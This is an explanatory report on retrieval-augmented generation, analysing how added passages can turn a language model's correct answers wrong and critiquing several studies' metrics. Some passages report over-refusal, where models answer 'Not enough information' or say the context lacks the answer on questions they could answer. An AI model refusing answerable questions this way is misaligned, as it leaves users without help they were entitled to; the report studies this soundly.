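# When retrieval makes language models worse: the costs of adding passages a model did not need

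## What retrieval augmentation is and when it is unnecessary

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a large language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word. Before the model answers, the system searches a collection of documents for text related to the question and adds what it finds to the prompt, the text given to the model. The collection may be Wikipedia, the open web or a company's own files. The model can then use facts that were missing from its training data or have changed since it was trained. In this report, parametric knowledge means what a model can answer from its trained weights alone, and context means the text in the prompt besides the question, mainly the retrieved passages.

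Retrieved passages can also cause a model to get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly on its own. *Self-Knowledge Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. The question was whether a German Shepherd would be welcome in an airport (the reference answer is "yes"). Without retrieval, InstructGPT answered yes, because German Shepherds often work as seeing-eye dogs. When the prompt included a retrieved passage about "Old German Shepherd Dog" as a controversial breed name, which didn't mention airports, InstructGPT answered no, because airports have strict rules about animals.

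The law supports answering "yes", at least in the United States. According to *Access & Advocacy*, the legal page of the American guide-dog organisation The Seeing Eye, federal and state laws guarantee blind people the right to bring their guide dogs into all aspects of life. The answer might fairly be different for someone travelling with a pet, so the example depends a little on how one reads "welcome".

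### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They described three problems with models that rely only on their weights: their stored knowledge is hard to revise, the source of an answer is hard to trace, and they sometimes make things up. A searchable collection helps with all three, since people can edit it and read the passages behind an answer. Their system answered factual questions better than comparable models without retrieval, and they could update its knowledge by swapping in a newer collection, without retraining.

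Before any question arrives, someone cuts the collection into passages. Lewis and colleagues, for example, cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words each. A component called the retriever then scores the passages against each question. Some retrievers match words. The standard one, BM25, scores a passage higher the more of the question's words it contains, and gives rare words more weight. Other retrievers use a neural network to turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers called embeddings, the vectors **q** and **d**, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The score is usually the dot product, s(q, d) = **q** · **d**. An embedding retriever can match "car" with "automobile", which a word-matcher misses. Both kinds of score measure how closely a passage is related to the question, not whether it contains the answer, and this causes much of the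 trouble with retrieval.

The system ranks the passages and keeps the best k. Lewis and colleagues trained with k set to 5 or 10, while *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tests values from 5 to 100. Some systems use a second model, called a reranker, to rescore and reorder the retrieved passages. The passages then go into the prompt. In *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024), the prompt begins with an instruction to extract a short answer from the documents, or to reply "NO-RES" if none of them contains it. The passages come next, then the question. The model then generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

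The original design handled passages differently. In one version, Lewis and colleagues had the model work out the probability of an answer *a* to a question *q* separately for each retrieved passage *z*, and then took a weighted sum:

p(a | q) ≈ Σ p(z | q) · p(a | q, z)

The weight p(z | q) came from the retriever, so a passage with a low score had little effect on the result. The usual design today joins all k passages into a single prompt. The retriever's scores then determine which passages are included, and often their order, but the model controls how much each passage affects the answer.

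### Comparing two answers to the same question

To see how passages changed a model's answer, we need to know what it would have answered without them. The probability that the model gives answer *a* to question *q* is p(a | q) with no passages and p(a | q, C) with context *C*. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) call these the prior and the context-conditional distributions in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*. In their example, a well-trained model asked for the official language of Austria should put nearly all its probability on German. If the question follows a sentence about a shocking new census that found Tagalog to be Austria's most common language, some of that probability will likely move to Tagalog.

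Added context can change the probability of an answer without changing which answer the model gives. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability of "German" falls from 0.95 to 0.60. The model still answers "German", so a test that checks only the answer will show no effect. Nguyen and colleagues propose a score that detects such shifts. In its simplest form, with one target answer *a\**, the score is p(a\* | q, C) − p(a\* | q), which is −0.35 here.

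Most studies nonetheless compare the answers themselves, and the central definition is based on that comparison. A question is known to a model if the model answers it correctly without passages, and unknown otherwise. Retrieval is unnecessary when the system supplies passages for a question the model would have handled correctly without them. Handling a question correctly can also mean declining it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) includes a request for information about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong. A model that replies that it has no record of the shop has handled the request correctly, and no passage could improve on that reply.

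Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, put the comparison into a formula, the gain from retrieval:

gain = log [ (Q(answer with C) + ε) / (Q(answer without C) + ε) ]

Q is a quality score against the reference answer, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The gain is positive if the passages helped and negative if they hurt. If an answer already has the maximum score, Q cannot rise, so the gain on known questions is zero or negative. Unnecessary retrieval can still have other uses, such as giving the reader a source to check.

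A question counts as "known" if the model answered it correctly, even by luck. A coin flip would answer the German Shepherd question correctly half the time. Checking the model's answer requires a reference answer, which a working system does not have. Methods for choosing when to retrieve, including Wang and colleagues', therefore have to predict whether a question is known.

With answers marked simply right or wrong, each question falls into one of four cells.

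| | Right with passages | Wrong with passages |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without passages (known)** | Right stays right (RR) | Right turns wrong (RW) |
| **Wrong without passages (unknown)** | Wrong turns right (WR) | Wrong stays wrong (WW) |

Gupta, Surolia and colleagues (2026) use the same four counts to calculate accuracy in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health*. Over N questions, accuracy is (RR + RW)/N without passages and (RR + WR)/N with them, so adding passages changes accuracy by (WR − RW)/N. This figure gives the difference between the number of answers that went from wrong to right (WR) and the number that went from right to wrong (RW), but not the size of either.

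Two hypothetical systems each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without retrieval and 70 with it. In the first, retrieval corrects 10 wrong answers and makes no right answers wrong. In the second, it corrects 25 but makes 15 right answers wrong. The average scores are identical, yet the second system now fails a quarter of the questions it used to get right. The evidence that it really improved is also weaker. McNemar's test, which Gupta and colleagues use for paired results like these, takes the difference between the number of answers corrected and the number made wrong, squares it, and divides by the sum of the two numbers. The result is 10 for the first system and 2.5 for the second, and only values above about 3.84 pass the usual 5 per cent threshold.

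Published rates of harm also use different denominators. *RAGRouter* (2025) defines a "negative interference rate", RW/(RR + RW), as the share of known questions that retrieval turns wrong, and a "positive gain rate", WR/(WR + WW), as the share of unknown questions that it turns right. Cao and colleagues use a "no-degradation rate", the share of all questions on which the answer with passages is at least as good as the answer without, averaged over different numbers and orders of passages. The imaginary system with 15 ruined answers has a negative interference rate of 25 per cent and a no-degradation rate of 85 per cent. Both figures are accurate, but the second looks much better, partly because it counts answers that were already wrong and stay wrong as not degraded.

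The WW cell counts refusals to answer and invented answers together, so the table shows no change when passages lead a model to give a confident, made-up answer instead of saying "I don't know". *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore sorts responses into correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations.

### True answers and supported answers

"Right" and "wrong" in the table refer to correctness, which is whether an answer is true, judged against a reference answer. Faithfulness to the context is whether the supplied passages support the answer. Bang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a made-up document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A model that copies "Mars" from the document is faithful but wrong. The correct answer, "Paris", has no support in the document.

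Given the same document, a model might abstain, replying that it cannot tell where the Games took place. If it would have answered "Paris" with an empty context, the abstention is an over-refusal, meaning that the model declined a question it could have answered correctly. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Of a hundred answers given with 90 per cent confidence, about ninety should be true. A model that copies false documents with 90 per cent confidence is badly calibrated, even if its answers are faithful to those documents.

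*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied text, defines a reasoning step as faithful if every claim in it is either directly supported by the references or validly deduced from them. A faithful step can therefore combine facts from two passages. Researchers also use "faithful" to describe written reasoning that reflects how the model actually reached its answer, but that is not the meaning used here.

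Whether a user wants an answer that is faithful to the context or one that is correct depends on the task. Someone asking what a contract provides wants its actual terms, even if the model has seen more sensible ones elsewhere, but someone asking where the Olympics were held wants the true answer, Paris, whatever the retrieved passage says. Benchmarks favor one measure or the other, sometimes without making this clear. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instructs models to answer strictly from the context, so it counts a true answer from memory as a fault, "internal knowledge leakage", whenever the context lacks the key information. A test of correctness would give the same answer full marks. Conversely, *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering agents for companies, points out that a response that admits to missing evidence may be faithful and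 still count as incorrect, because the question had an answer.

"Hallucination" has the same ambiguity. Bang and colleagues use it for output that is inconsistent with the training data or with the input, so "Paris" is a hallucination if the user asked what the document contains. Joren and colleagues use it for a wrong answer where the model could have abstained. A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

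### What the passages can contain

Cuconasu and colleagues illustrate the kinds of passage with a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse. A gold passage supports the correct answer, so here it would describe Napoleon's own horse. (They use "gold" only for the one passage that the dataset's makers attached to the question, but here it means any passage that supports the correct answer.) A passage about the horse of Joséphine, his first wife, is related to the question but lacks the answer. It is a distracting passage if it draws the model towards a wrong answer, such as the colour of her horse. An unrelated passage might be about tax law. Researchers usually have to add unrelated passages on purpose, by drawing them at random from the collection.

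A passage may also contradict the answer the model would have given from memory, which is called a knowledge conflict. Either one may be right. Bang and colleagues describe a model that names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics because its training data ends in September 2023. A passage about the Paris Games contradicts that model, but it is a gold passage. Experimenters often build the opposite case, in which the passage is wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a benchmark with "counterfactual" passages that contain a deliberately wrong answer. Results from such passages show how models handle false text, and may not apply to every disagreement between a passage and a model.

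These labels apply to single passages, but the model has to work from all the passages together. Joren and colleagues define sufficiency for the whole context. A question *Q* with context *C* has sufficient context if and only if there is some answer *A′* that is plausible given *C*. A plausible answer must be of the right type, so a question about a birthplace needs a location. If the context says only that Bob's mother was born in New York, it is insufficient for the question of where Bob was born. If it also says that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, it is sufficient. Ambiguity can also make a context insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but it is enough if the context also mentions his weekend train to Marseille.

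The definition of sufficient context does not use a reference answer, so a deployed system can apply it before anyone knows the correct answer. This also means that a sufficient context can be false. For example, a document wrongly placing the 2024 Olympics in Madrid would be sufficient for the question of where they were held. If a second document placing them in Paris were added, and nothing in the context showed which was right, the context would become insufficient, because Joren and colleagues count contradictory information as a failure to settle the question.

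Sufficiency and necessity are independent. *IRB* (2026), a method for generating factuality tests, classifies questions by whether the model can answer them alone and whether the retriever found the right documents. A known question with accurate retrieval is "redundant", and a known question with failed retrieval is a case of "resilience". An unknown question is a case of "augmentation" if retrieval succeeds and "hopeless" if it fails. Retrieval is unnecessary in both of the known cases. These names don't indicate whether the model answered correctly after retrieval. The German Shepherd question is a case of "resilience", yet InstructGPT abandoned its correct answer.

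A gold passage also does not guarantee a correct answer, even when it is the only passage in the prompt. In an example from Cuconasu and colleagues, a model was asked who owned the Millennium Falcon, the spaceship in *Star Wars*, before Han Solo. According to the passage, Han Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian in a card game, but the model answered "Han Solo".

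## How often retrieval helps and how often it harms

Retrieval corrects some answers and spoils others, so its effect on accuracy depends partly on how many questions the model already knows. Call the known share p. The gain is the share of unknown questions that passages turn right, and the loss is the share of known questions that they turn wrong. Then

net change = (1 − p) × gain − p × loss

This is the earlier figure, (WR − RW)/N, rewritten to bring out the known share. Retrieval raises accuracy when

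(1 − p) × gain > p × loss

Adding p × gain to both sides gives gain > p × (gain + loss), and therefore

p < gain / (gain + loss)

The fraction on the right is the share of questions the model must already know for retrieval's gains and losses to cancel. If passages spoil known answers at the same rate as they correct unknown ones, retrieval raises overall accuracy until the model knows half the answers. If the spoiling rate is nine times higher, that threshold falls to a tenth.

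The rule assumes that the gain and the loss stay fixed as p varies, which is only roughly true. The questions a model can answer without retrieval tend to be about famous subjects, and a retriever may do better or worse on those. The break-even share for one set of questions is therefore a rough guide to the share for another.

### A test on small models

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) applied this accounting to five models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Half of the 1,000 questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and half came from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. The four conditions were no passages, passages from BM25, passages from an embedding retriever, and an "oracle" condition in which the first passage contained the reference answer as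 a string of text. Such a passage existed for 756 questions, and the main results cover those questions and the four smaller models.

The largest of the four was Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. It knew 18.5 per cent of the questions. Passages from the embedding retriever gave it a gain of 8.0 per cent and a loss of 51.2 per cent, so in percentage points

net change = 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0

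The break-even known share is 8.0/(8.0 + 51.2), or about 13.5 per cent. The model's known share was higher, so the losses outweighed the gains. In the oracle condition, the gain rose to 14.6 and the loss fell to 41.6, for a net change of +4.2 points. The same arithmetic works for the two smaller Qwen models.

| Model and passages | Known share (%) | Gain (%) | Loss (%) | Net change (points) | Break-even known share (%) |
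|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, embedding retriever | 9.0 | 4.6 | 64.0 | −1.6 | 6.7 |
| 3B, embedding retriever | 13.6 | 6.2 | 53.6 | −1.9 | 10.4 |
| 7B, embedding retriever | 18.5 | 8.0 | 51.2 | −3.0 | 13.5 |
| 1.5B, oracle | 9.0 | 10.0 | 57.0 | +4.0 | 14.9 |
| 3B, oracle | 13.6 | 12.8 | 45.6 | +4.9 | 21.9 |
| 7B, oracle | 18.5 | 14.6 | 41.6 | +4.2 | 26.0 |

The smallest model, with 360 million parameters, answered only 11 of the 756 questions correctly without retrieval. It got all 11 wrong with retrieval, but that is too few questions to support a conclusion.

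Adding passages lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy under all three prompts that Pandey tried on 200 questions. The model got 19.5 per cent right without passages. With them, it got 12.0 per cent when told to answer from the context, 12.5 per cent when allowed to ignore unhelpful context and rely on its own knowledge, and 9.0 per cent when the passages were added as reference material with no instruction about them. An instruction to answer from the passages could push a model to disregard what it knows, but accuracy also fell without that instruction. Even on questions where the retrieved text contained the answer string, the model scored at most 28.6 per cent with passages, against 37.1 per cent without them.

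Pandey had compressed the weights of the four smaller models to 4 bits each, which might have made it easier for passages to mislead them. As a check, Pandey ran the fifth model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, at 16-bit precision on 200 questions from Natural Questions. It answered 24.0 per cent correctly without passages and between 16.5 and 17.5 per cent with them, depending on the retriever. Compression therefore probably doesn't explain the drop in accuracy, although this check had no oracle condition.

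### How far those figures can be trusted

The calculation for the 7-billion-parameter model mixes two sets of questions. Pandey measured gain and loss on the 756 questions with an oracle passage, but 18.5 per cent appears to be the known share of all 1,000. The percentages for the 756 correspond to 166 known questions and 590 unknown ones, a known share of 22 per cent. Counts derived this way for all four models give 2,588 wrong answers in the oracle condition, which matches the total Pandey reports. On those 756 questions, the embedding retriever's passages corrected 47 answers and spoiled 85, a net change of −5.0 points. The oracle passages corrected 86 and spoiled 69, a net change of +2.2. Both changes are in the same direction as in the calculation that used 18.5 per cent, but each is about two points less favourable to retrieval.

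A bigger doubt about the loss of 51.2 per cent is that some of it would happen with no passages at all. Pandey sorted questions into known and unknown by a single run without passages, so accuracy on known questions starts at 100 per cent and can only fall, while accuracy on unknown ones starts at zero and can only rise. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and it answers them all twice without help. It gets about 20 right each time, but mostly different ones. On the second run, it gets about 16 of the first 20 wrong and about 16 of the other 80 right. This would count as a loss of 80 per cent and a gain of 20 per cent, even though neither the model nor its input has changed.

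Real models are less erratic than that, but any change to a prompt can flip an answer the model gets right only some of the time. A second run without passages, perhaps with a reworded prompt, would have measured how much of the loss came from this instability. The net change is a safer measure than either rate because these random flips cancel out on average, and in the invented example it is correctly zero.

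Pandey's scoring also inflates the loss. Exact match accepts an answer only if it equals the reference answer, ignoring case, articles and punctuation. One model's answer was that, according to the context, the Eiffel Tower was built between 1887 and 1889 for the World's Fair. It scored zero because the reference answer was "1889". Passages encourage longer answers like this, but a question counted as known only if the model's answer without passages was short enough to match. Some "spoiled" answers may therefore be correct but too long to match. Pandey estimates that accepting wordy and partial answers would raise the 7-billion-parameter model's oracle gain from 14.6 to about 21 per cent, but gives no corresponding correction for the loss.

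Many of the oracle passages may not have supported the answer, because Pandey chose them by string match, and a passage can contain "1889" without mentioning the Eiffel Tower. The collection held only about 2 per cent of Wikipedia, yet three-quarters of the questions had a match in it. It would be surprising if so small a sample supported that many answers, so a good number of the matches are probably accidental. For HotpotQA, even a relevant passage may supply only half of the information the question needs. Pandey found that dropping the lowest-scoring 15 per cent of oracle passages changed accuracy by at most one point, but this is reassuring only if accidental matches were rare and scored low.

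This weakens two of Pandey's conclusions. The first is that small models cannot use what they retrieve. A low gain is unsurprising if the passage doesn't support the answer. The second is that adding context causes the damage, whatever the quality of that context. This conclusion rests on the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, which lost about as many known answers with oracle passages as with ordinary ones (the differences were not statistically significant). If many oracle passages were accidental matches, the two conditions differed less in quality than their labels suggest.

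The small collection hurt ordinary retrieval too. The embedding retriever's top five passages contained the answer string for only about a quarter of the questions. With all of Wikipedia to search, it would surely have found more answers, which should raise the gain and might reduce the loss. Pandey's net loss of three points is good evidence that small models can do worse with poor retrieval than with none, but weak evidence about other combinations of models and retrievers.

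### Famous facts and obscure ones

An earlier study found a net benefit from retrieval with a model that could answer a much larger share of the questions without it. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, from facts in Wikidata, a public database. They measured the popularity of each question's subject by its monthly Wikipedia page views. One of the ten models they tested, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 called davinci-003, answered every question once alone and once with the top paragraph from an embedding retriever. It was right both times on 24 per cent of the questions, right only without the paragraph on 10 per cent, right only with it on 17 per cent, and wrong both times on 49 per cent.

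The model therefore answered 34 per cent of the questions correctly without retrieval (the known share). Retrieval corrected 17 of every 66 wrong answers (a gain of about 26 per cent) and turned 10 of every 34 right answers wrong (a loss of about 29 per cent), so accuracy rose by 7 percentage points. At these rates, retrieval would stop improving overall accuracy once the known share reached about 47 per cent.

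Most of the harm came from failed searches. When retrieval made a right answer wrong, the retrieved paragraph contained the reference answer only 14 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent across all questions and 88 per cent when retrieval corrected a wrong answer. Wordiness can't explain this loss, because an answer passed if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it, which is a more lenient rule than Pandey's.

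Whether retrieval helped depended largely on the popularity of a question's subject. Retrieval had a clear advantage on obscure subjects, while the model's memory did as well or better on famous ones. Larger models did not close the gap. On the 4,000 least popular questions, davinci-003 scored 19 per cent without retrieval and GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, scored 16 per cent. A model with only 2.7 billion parameters outscored davinci-003 on those questions once it had retrieved paragraphs. In the formula, p is high for famous subjects and low for obscure ones, so a single average obscures the difference between them. Some of the answers counted as "known" were guesses, since models often answered "red" when asked for an object's colour.

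A subject's fame is a rough measure, though, because some facts about famous people are obscure. Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, therefore counted how often Wikipedia mentioned each subject together with the relation in question, such as a person and their place of education. Their dataset, WiTQA, has 14,837 questions. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that George H. W. Bush attended Yale. BM25 then retrieved a passage about his presidential library, which is on the Texas A&M campus, and the model changed its answer to Texas A&M. For the little-known novelist Ellen Litman, GPT-3.5 guessed Stanford, but a passage about her life led it to the right answer, the University of Pittsburgh.

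Maekawa and colleagues tested ten models, from the 60-million-parameter Flan-T5-small to GPT-4. Ordinary retrievers improved the small and medium models by up to 49.2 per cent. They helped Llama-2 and the GPT models less, and sometimes made them worse, partly because the GPT models often replied that the context did not provide the information instead of answering.

When Wikipedia mentioned a subject often but the relevant relation rarely, BM25's top passage contained an answer less than 60 per cent of the time, because it had to pick the right passage out of many about the same subject. But two embedding retrievers trained on questions about Wikipedia found the answer more often than the models gave it without retrieval, for both common and rare facts. So whether a question is a good candidate for retrieval can depend on the retriever. Both research groups then used popularity to decide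 when to retrieve.

WiTQA also includes a supporting passage for every question, which Maekawa and colleagues selected with a model that judges whether a passage implies the fact. Every model improved with these passages, and even Flan-T5-small reached 78.1 per cent. Pandey found only 14.6 per cent for a model over a hundred times larger, but the two tests differ in several ways. The WiTQA passages are short and come one at a time, the scoring accepts wordy answers, and Flan-T5's training included question answering. The most important difference may be that the WiTQA passages were much more likely to support the answer. Small models can evidently use a good passage, at least for simple factual questions.

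### Large gains from search

Some published gains from retrieval are far larger than any of the losses above. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 300 sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which labels many of its statements as low, medium, high or very high confidence. The model had to predict these labels without seeing them. Web search raised its accuracy from 48.7 to 89.3 per cent, and that of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash from 45.0 to 88.3 per cent.

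By the break-even rule, this result strongly favours retrieval. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong on 10.7 per cent of the sentences with search, so even if it would have labelled all of those correctly without search, the loss could not exceed 22 per cent, while the gain was at least 79 per cent. With any pair of rates that fits these totals, search would improve accuracy until the model already knew more than four-fifths of the labels.

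The search may have found the confidence labels themselves. The IPCC reports are public and print the label in brackets at the end of each sentence, so a search for the sentence could return its label for the model to copy. Lacombe and colleagues report no step to block those pages. They conclude that the models were held back more by access to evidence than by ability to reason. That may be so, but copying the labels would produce the same score. A classifier trained on thousands of these sentences reached only 53.7 per cent, which also suggests that the models may have looked up the labels. The result shows that search can supply a fact the model lacks, but not that it improves a model's judgement of scientific evidence.

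Answers leak into other search tests too. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used medical exam questions to test systems that search and read web pages over many steps. Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial system, opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from one benchmark. Most of their tests used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open system. Once it had found a leaked answer, it was right over 95 per cent of the time on most of the benchmarks, however hard the questions were.

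Leaks don't account for all of the benefit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4 per cent, but search raised Tongyi DeepResearch's accuracy by 9 to 15 points on three of six medical benchmarks. On the other three, where the system already scored 73 to 92 per cent without search, the increase was only 2 to 3 points, so leaks could explain much of it. Search did little harm even on these three. On medical questions from MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark, the system scored 92.0 per cent without search and 94.9 per cent with it, so it can have got wrong at most 5.6 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly without search, about a ninth of the loss that Pandey measured.

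In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) tested recent commercial models with and without web search on 783 questions about facts that predate the end of their training, such as who held an office in a particular year. When search was available, the models could use it up to twice per question or not at all. OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 75.5 per cent without search to 90.7 per cent with it, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 73.1 to 86.8 per cent. The smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each gained more than 30 points.

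Kale chose these questions as ones that should not need retrieval, yet GPT-5 missed a quarter of them without search. A model can't necessarily recall a fact that was public before its training ended. With search available, GPT-5 got 9.3 per cent of the questions wrong, so search can have spoiled at most about 12 per cent of the answers it got right unaided. The ceiling for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is about 18 per cent. These ceilings reflect both good decisions about when to search and resistance to bad results, because a model can't be misled by results it never retrieves.

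### Whether the harm shrinks with scale

Bad passages may mislead a larger model less often, but the model also has more right answers to lose. Among the Qwen models that Pandey tested with ordinary retrieval, the loss fell from 64.0 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to 51.2 per cent at 7 billion, but the known share doubled and the net change worsened from −1.6 to −3.0 points. This pattern fits the results of Maekawa and colleagues, who found a shrinking and sometimes negative benefit for Llama-2 and the GPT models. For retrieval to keep helping as models improve, the loss has to fall faster than the known share rises, or the gain has to grow.

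To isolate the effect of model size, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained their own models, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on text from a single collection. Retrieval improved the probability of the correct answer more for smaller and less-trained models on seven of nine benchmarks, but it improved accuracy more for larger, better-trained models on most of the multiple-choice benchmarks. Both results can hold because a passage can make the correct answer more probable while a wrong answer remains the most probable.

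They also let models retrieve from their own training text. This gave 72 to 92 per cent of the benefit of retrieving from new text, so, as in Kale's test, models had not necessarily learned the facts they had seen in training. The study does not separate questions the models could already answer from those they could not, and its largest model is far smaller than those in commercial use.

Evidence on stronger models with ordinary passages is fairly reassuring. Cao and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,891 questions and claims, using passages returned by BM25 or an embedding retriever. All the models scored above 75 per cent on the no-degradation rate, but this is a lenient measure, and retrieval may still have worsened up to a quarter of the answers.

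Cao and colleagues also calculated the score each model would get if it never did worse with more passages than with fewer. GPT-5 would gain 8 points and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 would gain 15, so the stronger model was already closer to the score it could reach. Both figures include some luck, since they keep the best of many attempts. Robustness was much lower on long answers to customer-support questions, partly because long answers vary more from one attempt to the next. The scoring probably contributes too. It measures overlap with a reference text, so even a slightly lower overlap counts as degradation, whereas short answers are marked right or wrong and often get the same mark with more passages as with fewer.

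Strong models with their own search tools can avoid the problem by not searching. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) asked five commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions with widely known answers, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. Without search, the models scored between 98.5 and 99.5 per cent, so searching could hardly have helped. With search available, GPT-5 mini and xAI's Grok 4 Fast used it on only two of the 200 questions. Because they searched so rarely, the test is weak evidence of how well they withstand a misleading page.

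Poor search results can still do a lot of damage when they reach a strong model. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on 90 questions, using stored search results that often contained a particular wrong answer. Without search, the models answered between 59 and 76 per cent of the questions correctly. When the results contained the wrong answer, the models switched to it on between 33 and 40 per cent of the questions they had previously got right. The samples are small (for Claude Sonnet 5 the plausible range is 14 to 55 per cent). The models also answered only once without search, so some of the changes could be random. That explanation is less likely here than in Pandey's study, because a model changing its answer at random would seldom choose the one in the search results.

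That loss applies when the search results are wrong, not to search in general. The same caution applies to *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025), which introduced a fact-checking dataset with many misleading documents. Every model did worse with retrieved documents than without them, and five documents often hurt performance more than one did, especially for the stronger models.

Accurate passages can also lower accuracy if the questions are easy enough. In an experiment from *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model answering questions about well-known people and things was about six points more accurate with no context than with untampered retrieved passages. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered the San Francisco 49ers without context but "Not enough information" with retrieved passages. The model lost such answers when the retriever had not found the answer and the model followed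 its instructions to rely on the evidence. A more capable model might follow those instructions even more strictly, so scale alone may not prevent this loss.

These experiments use different questions, retrievers and scoring, so their results can't be combined into a single curve of loss against model size. Most plausibly, on ordinary factual questions with decent search, the loss is much smaller for today's strong models than for the small ones, and usually smaller than the gain. The loss remains large when the search results are misleading or the task is poorly suited to a search engine. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 76.3 per cent on *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a collection of riddles from many cultures, and web search lowered its accuracy by 11.8 points. Reviewers classified its errors on the riddles it had solved only without search, and in 39 per cent of these errors it had named the wrong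 thing of the right kind. Search may make models rely more on familiar keywords. One Swahili riddle from Kenya asks for the home of the "Lunatic Express", a nickname for the Uganda Railway, and several models answered with the railway itself.

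## How irrelevant passages and added length cause errors

A retriever returns its best-scoring passages even when none of them contains the answer, and these passages are usually about the right subject. They can do more damage than unrelated passages because they can contain a wrong answer of the right type. Suppose a user asks when Abraham Lincoln was born, and the retrieved passage says that his eldest son, Robert Todd Lincoln, was born on August 1, 1843. The model could mistake that date for the father's date of birth. A passage about tax law would contain nothing that could pass for an answer, so the model could more easily ignore it and answer from memory, or abstain.

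The statement about Robert Lincoln is true, so a passage can mislead a model without containing any error. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a test that uses similar true statements. The model is asked for the castle of Stannis Baratheon, a character in *Game of Thrones*, and some of the surrounding records give the castles of Robert, Renly and Joffrey Baratheon. A model that matches only the surname will pick the wrong castle.

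### Measuring distraction

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, use the Lincoln example and propose a way to measure how strongly a passage distracts a given model. The model receives a question and a single passage that lacks the answer. Its instructions are to answer from the passage, without using its own knowledge, and to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer. The distracting effect (DE) of passage *p* on question *q* is the probability that the model does anything else:

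DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

If the model gives "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.9, the DE is 0.1. Measuring the DE takes little compute because it requires only the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", so the model does not have to write an answer. To make sure the passages lacked the answer, the researchers removed any that contained the reference answer or that a separate model judged to imply it.

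The score counts a model as distracted whether the passage misled it or it ignored its instructions and answered correctly from memory. Amiraz and colleagues argue that this second behavior should affect all passages for a question about equally, so the score can still rank them. That seems fair for rankings, but less so when they sort passages by fixed cut-offs. Falcon-3-3B, one of their seven models, often failed to abstain whatever the passage contained, so nearly every passage received a high score.

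They obtained passages in several ways. One was ordinary retrieval from Wikipedia with an embedding retriever, with or without a reranker. Another was a modified retriever that subtracted the embedding of the answer from that of the question and searched with the result, **q** − **a**, to find passages close to the question but far from its answer. They also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write four kinds of passage:

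- a related topic, such as Robert Lincoln's birth
- a hypothetical or altered situation in which the answer would be different
- a wrong answer that the passage denies ("It is a common misconception that...")
- a wrong answer that the passage states as uncertain ("may have been").

On average, the most distracting passages came from ordinary retrieval followed by reranking. The least distracting of the written passages were those on a related topic, like the one in the Lincoln example. That example shows how distraction can work, but an answer of the right type is evidently not enough to make a passage highly distracting, perhaps because a model can easily reject a passage about a different person.

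Some of the retrieved passages are much harder to reject. For example, one question was when the Japanese cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The gold passage gave April 2005, while another said that episodes dubbed by the company Funimation ran on the channel from September 29, 2007. Given both passages, Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, answered with the 2007 date. The second passage had the maximum DE of 1.0 for all seven models. Read alone, it appears to answer the question, and only someone who knew of the earlier broadcasts would spot the problem. It might count as sufficient context under the definition of Joren and colleagues, which requires only a plausible answer.

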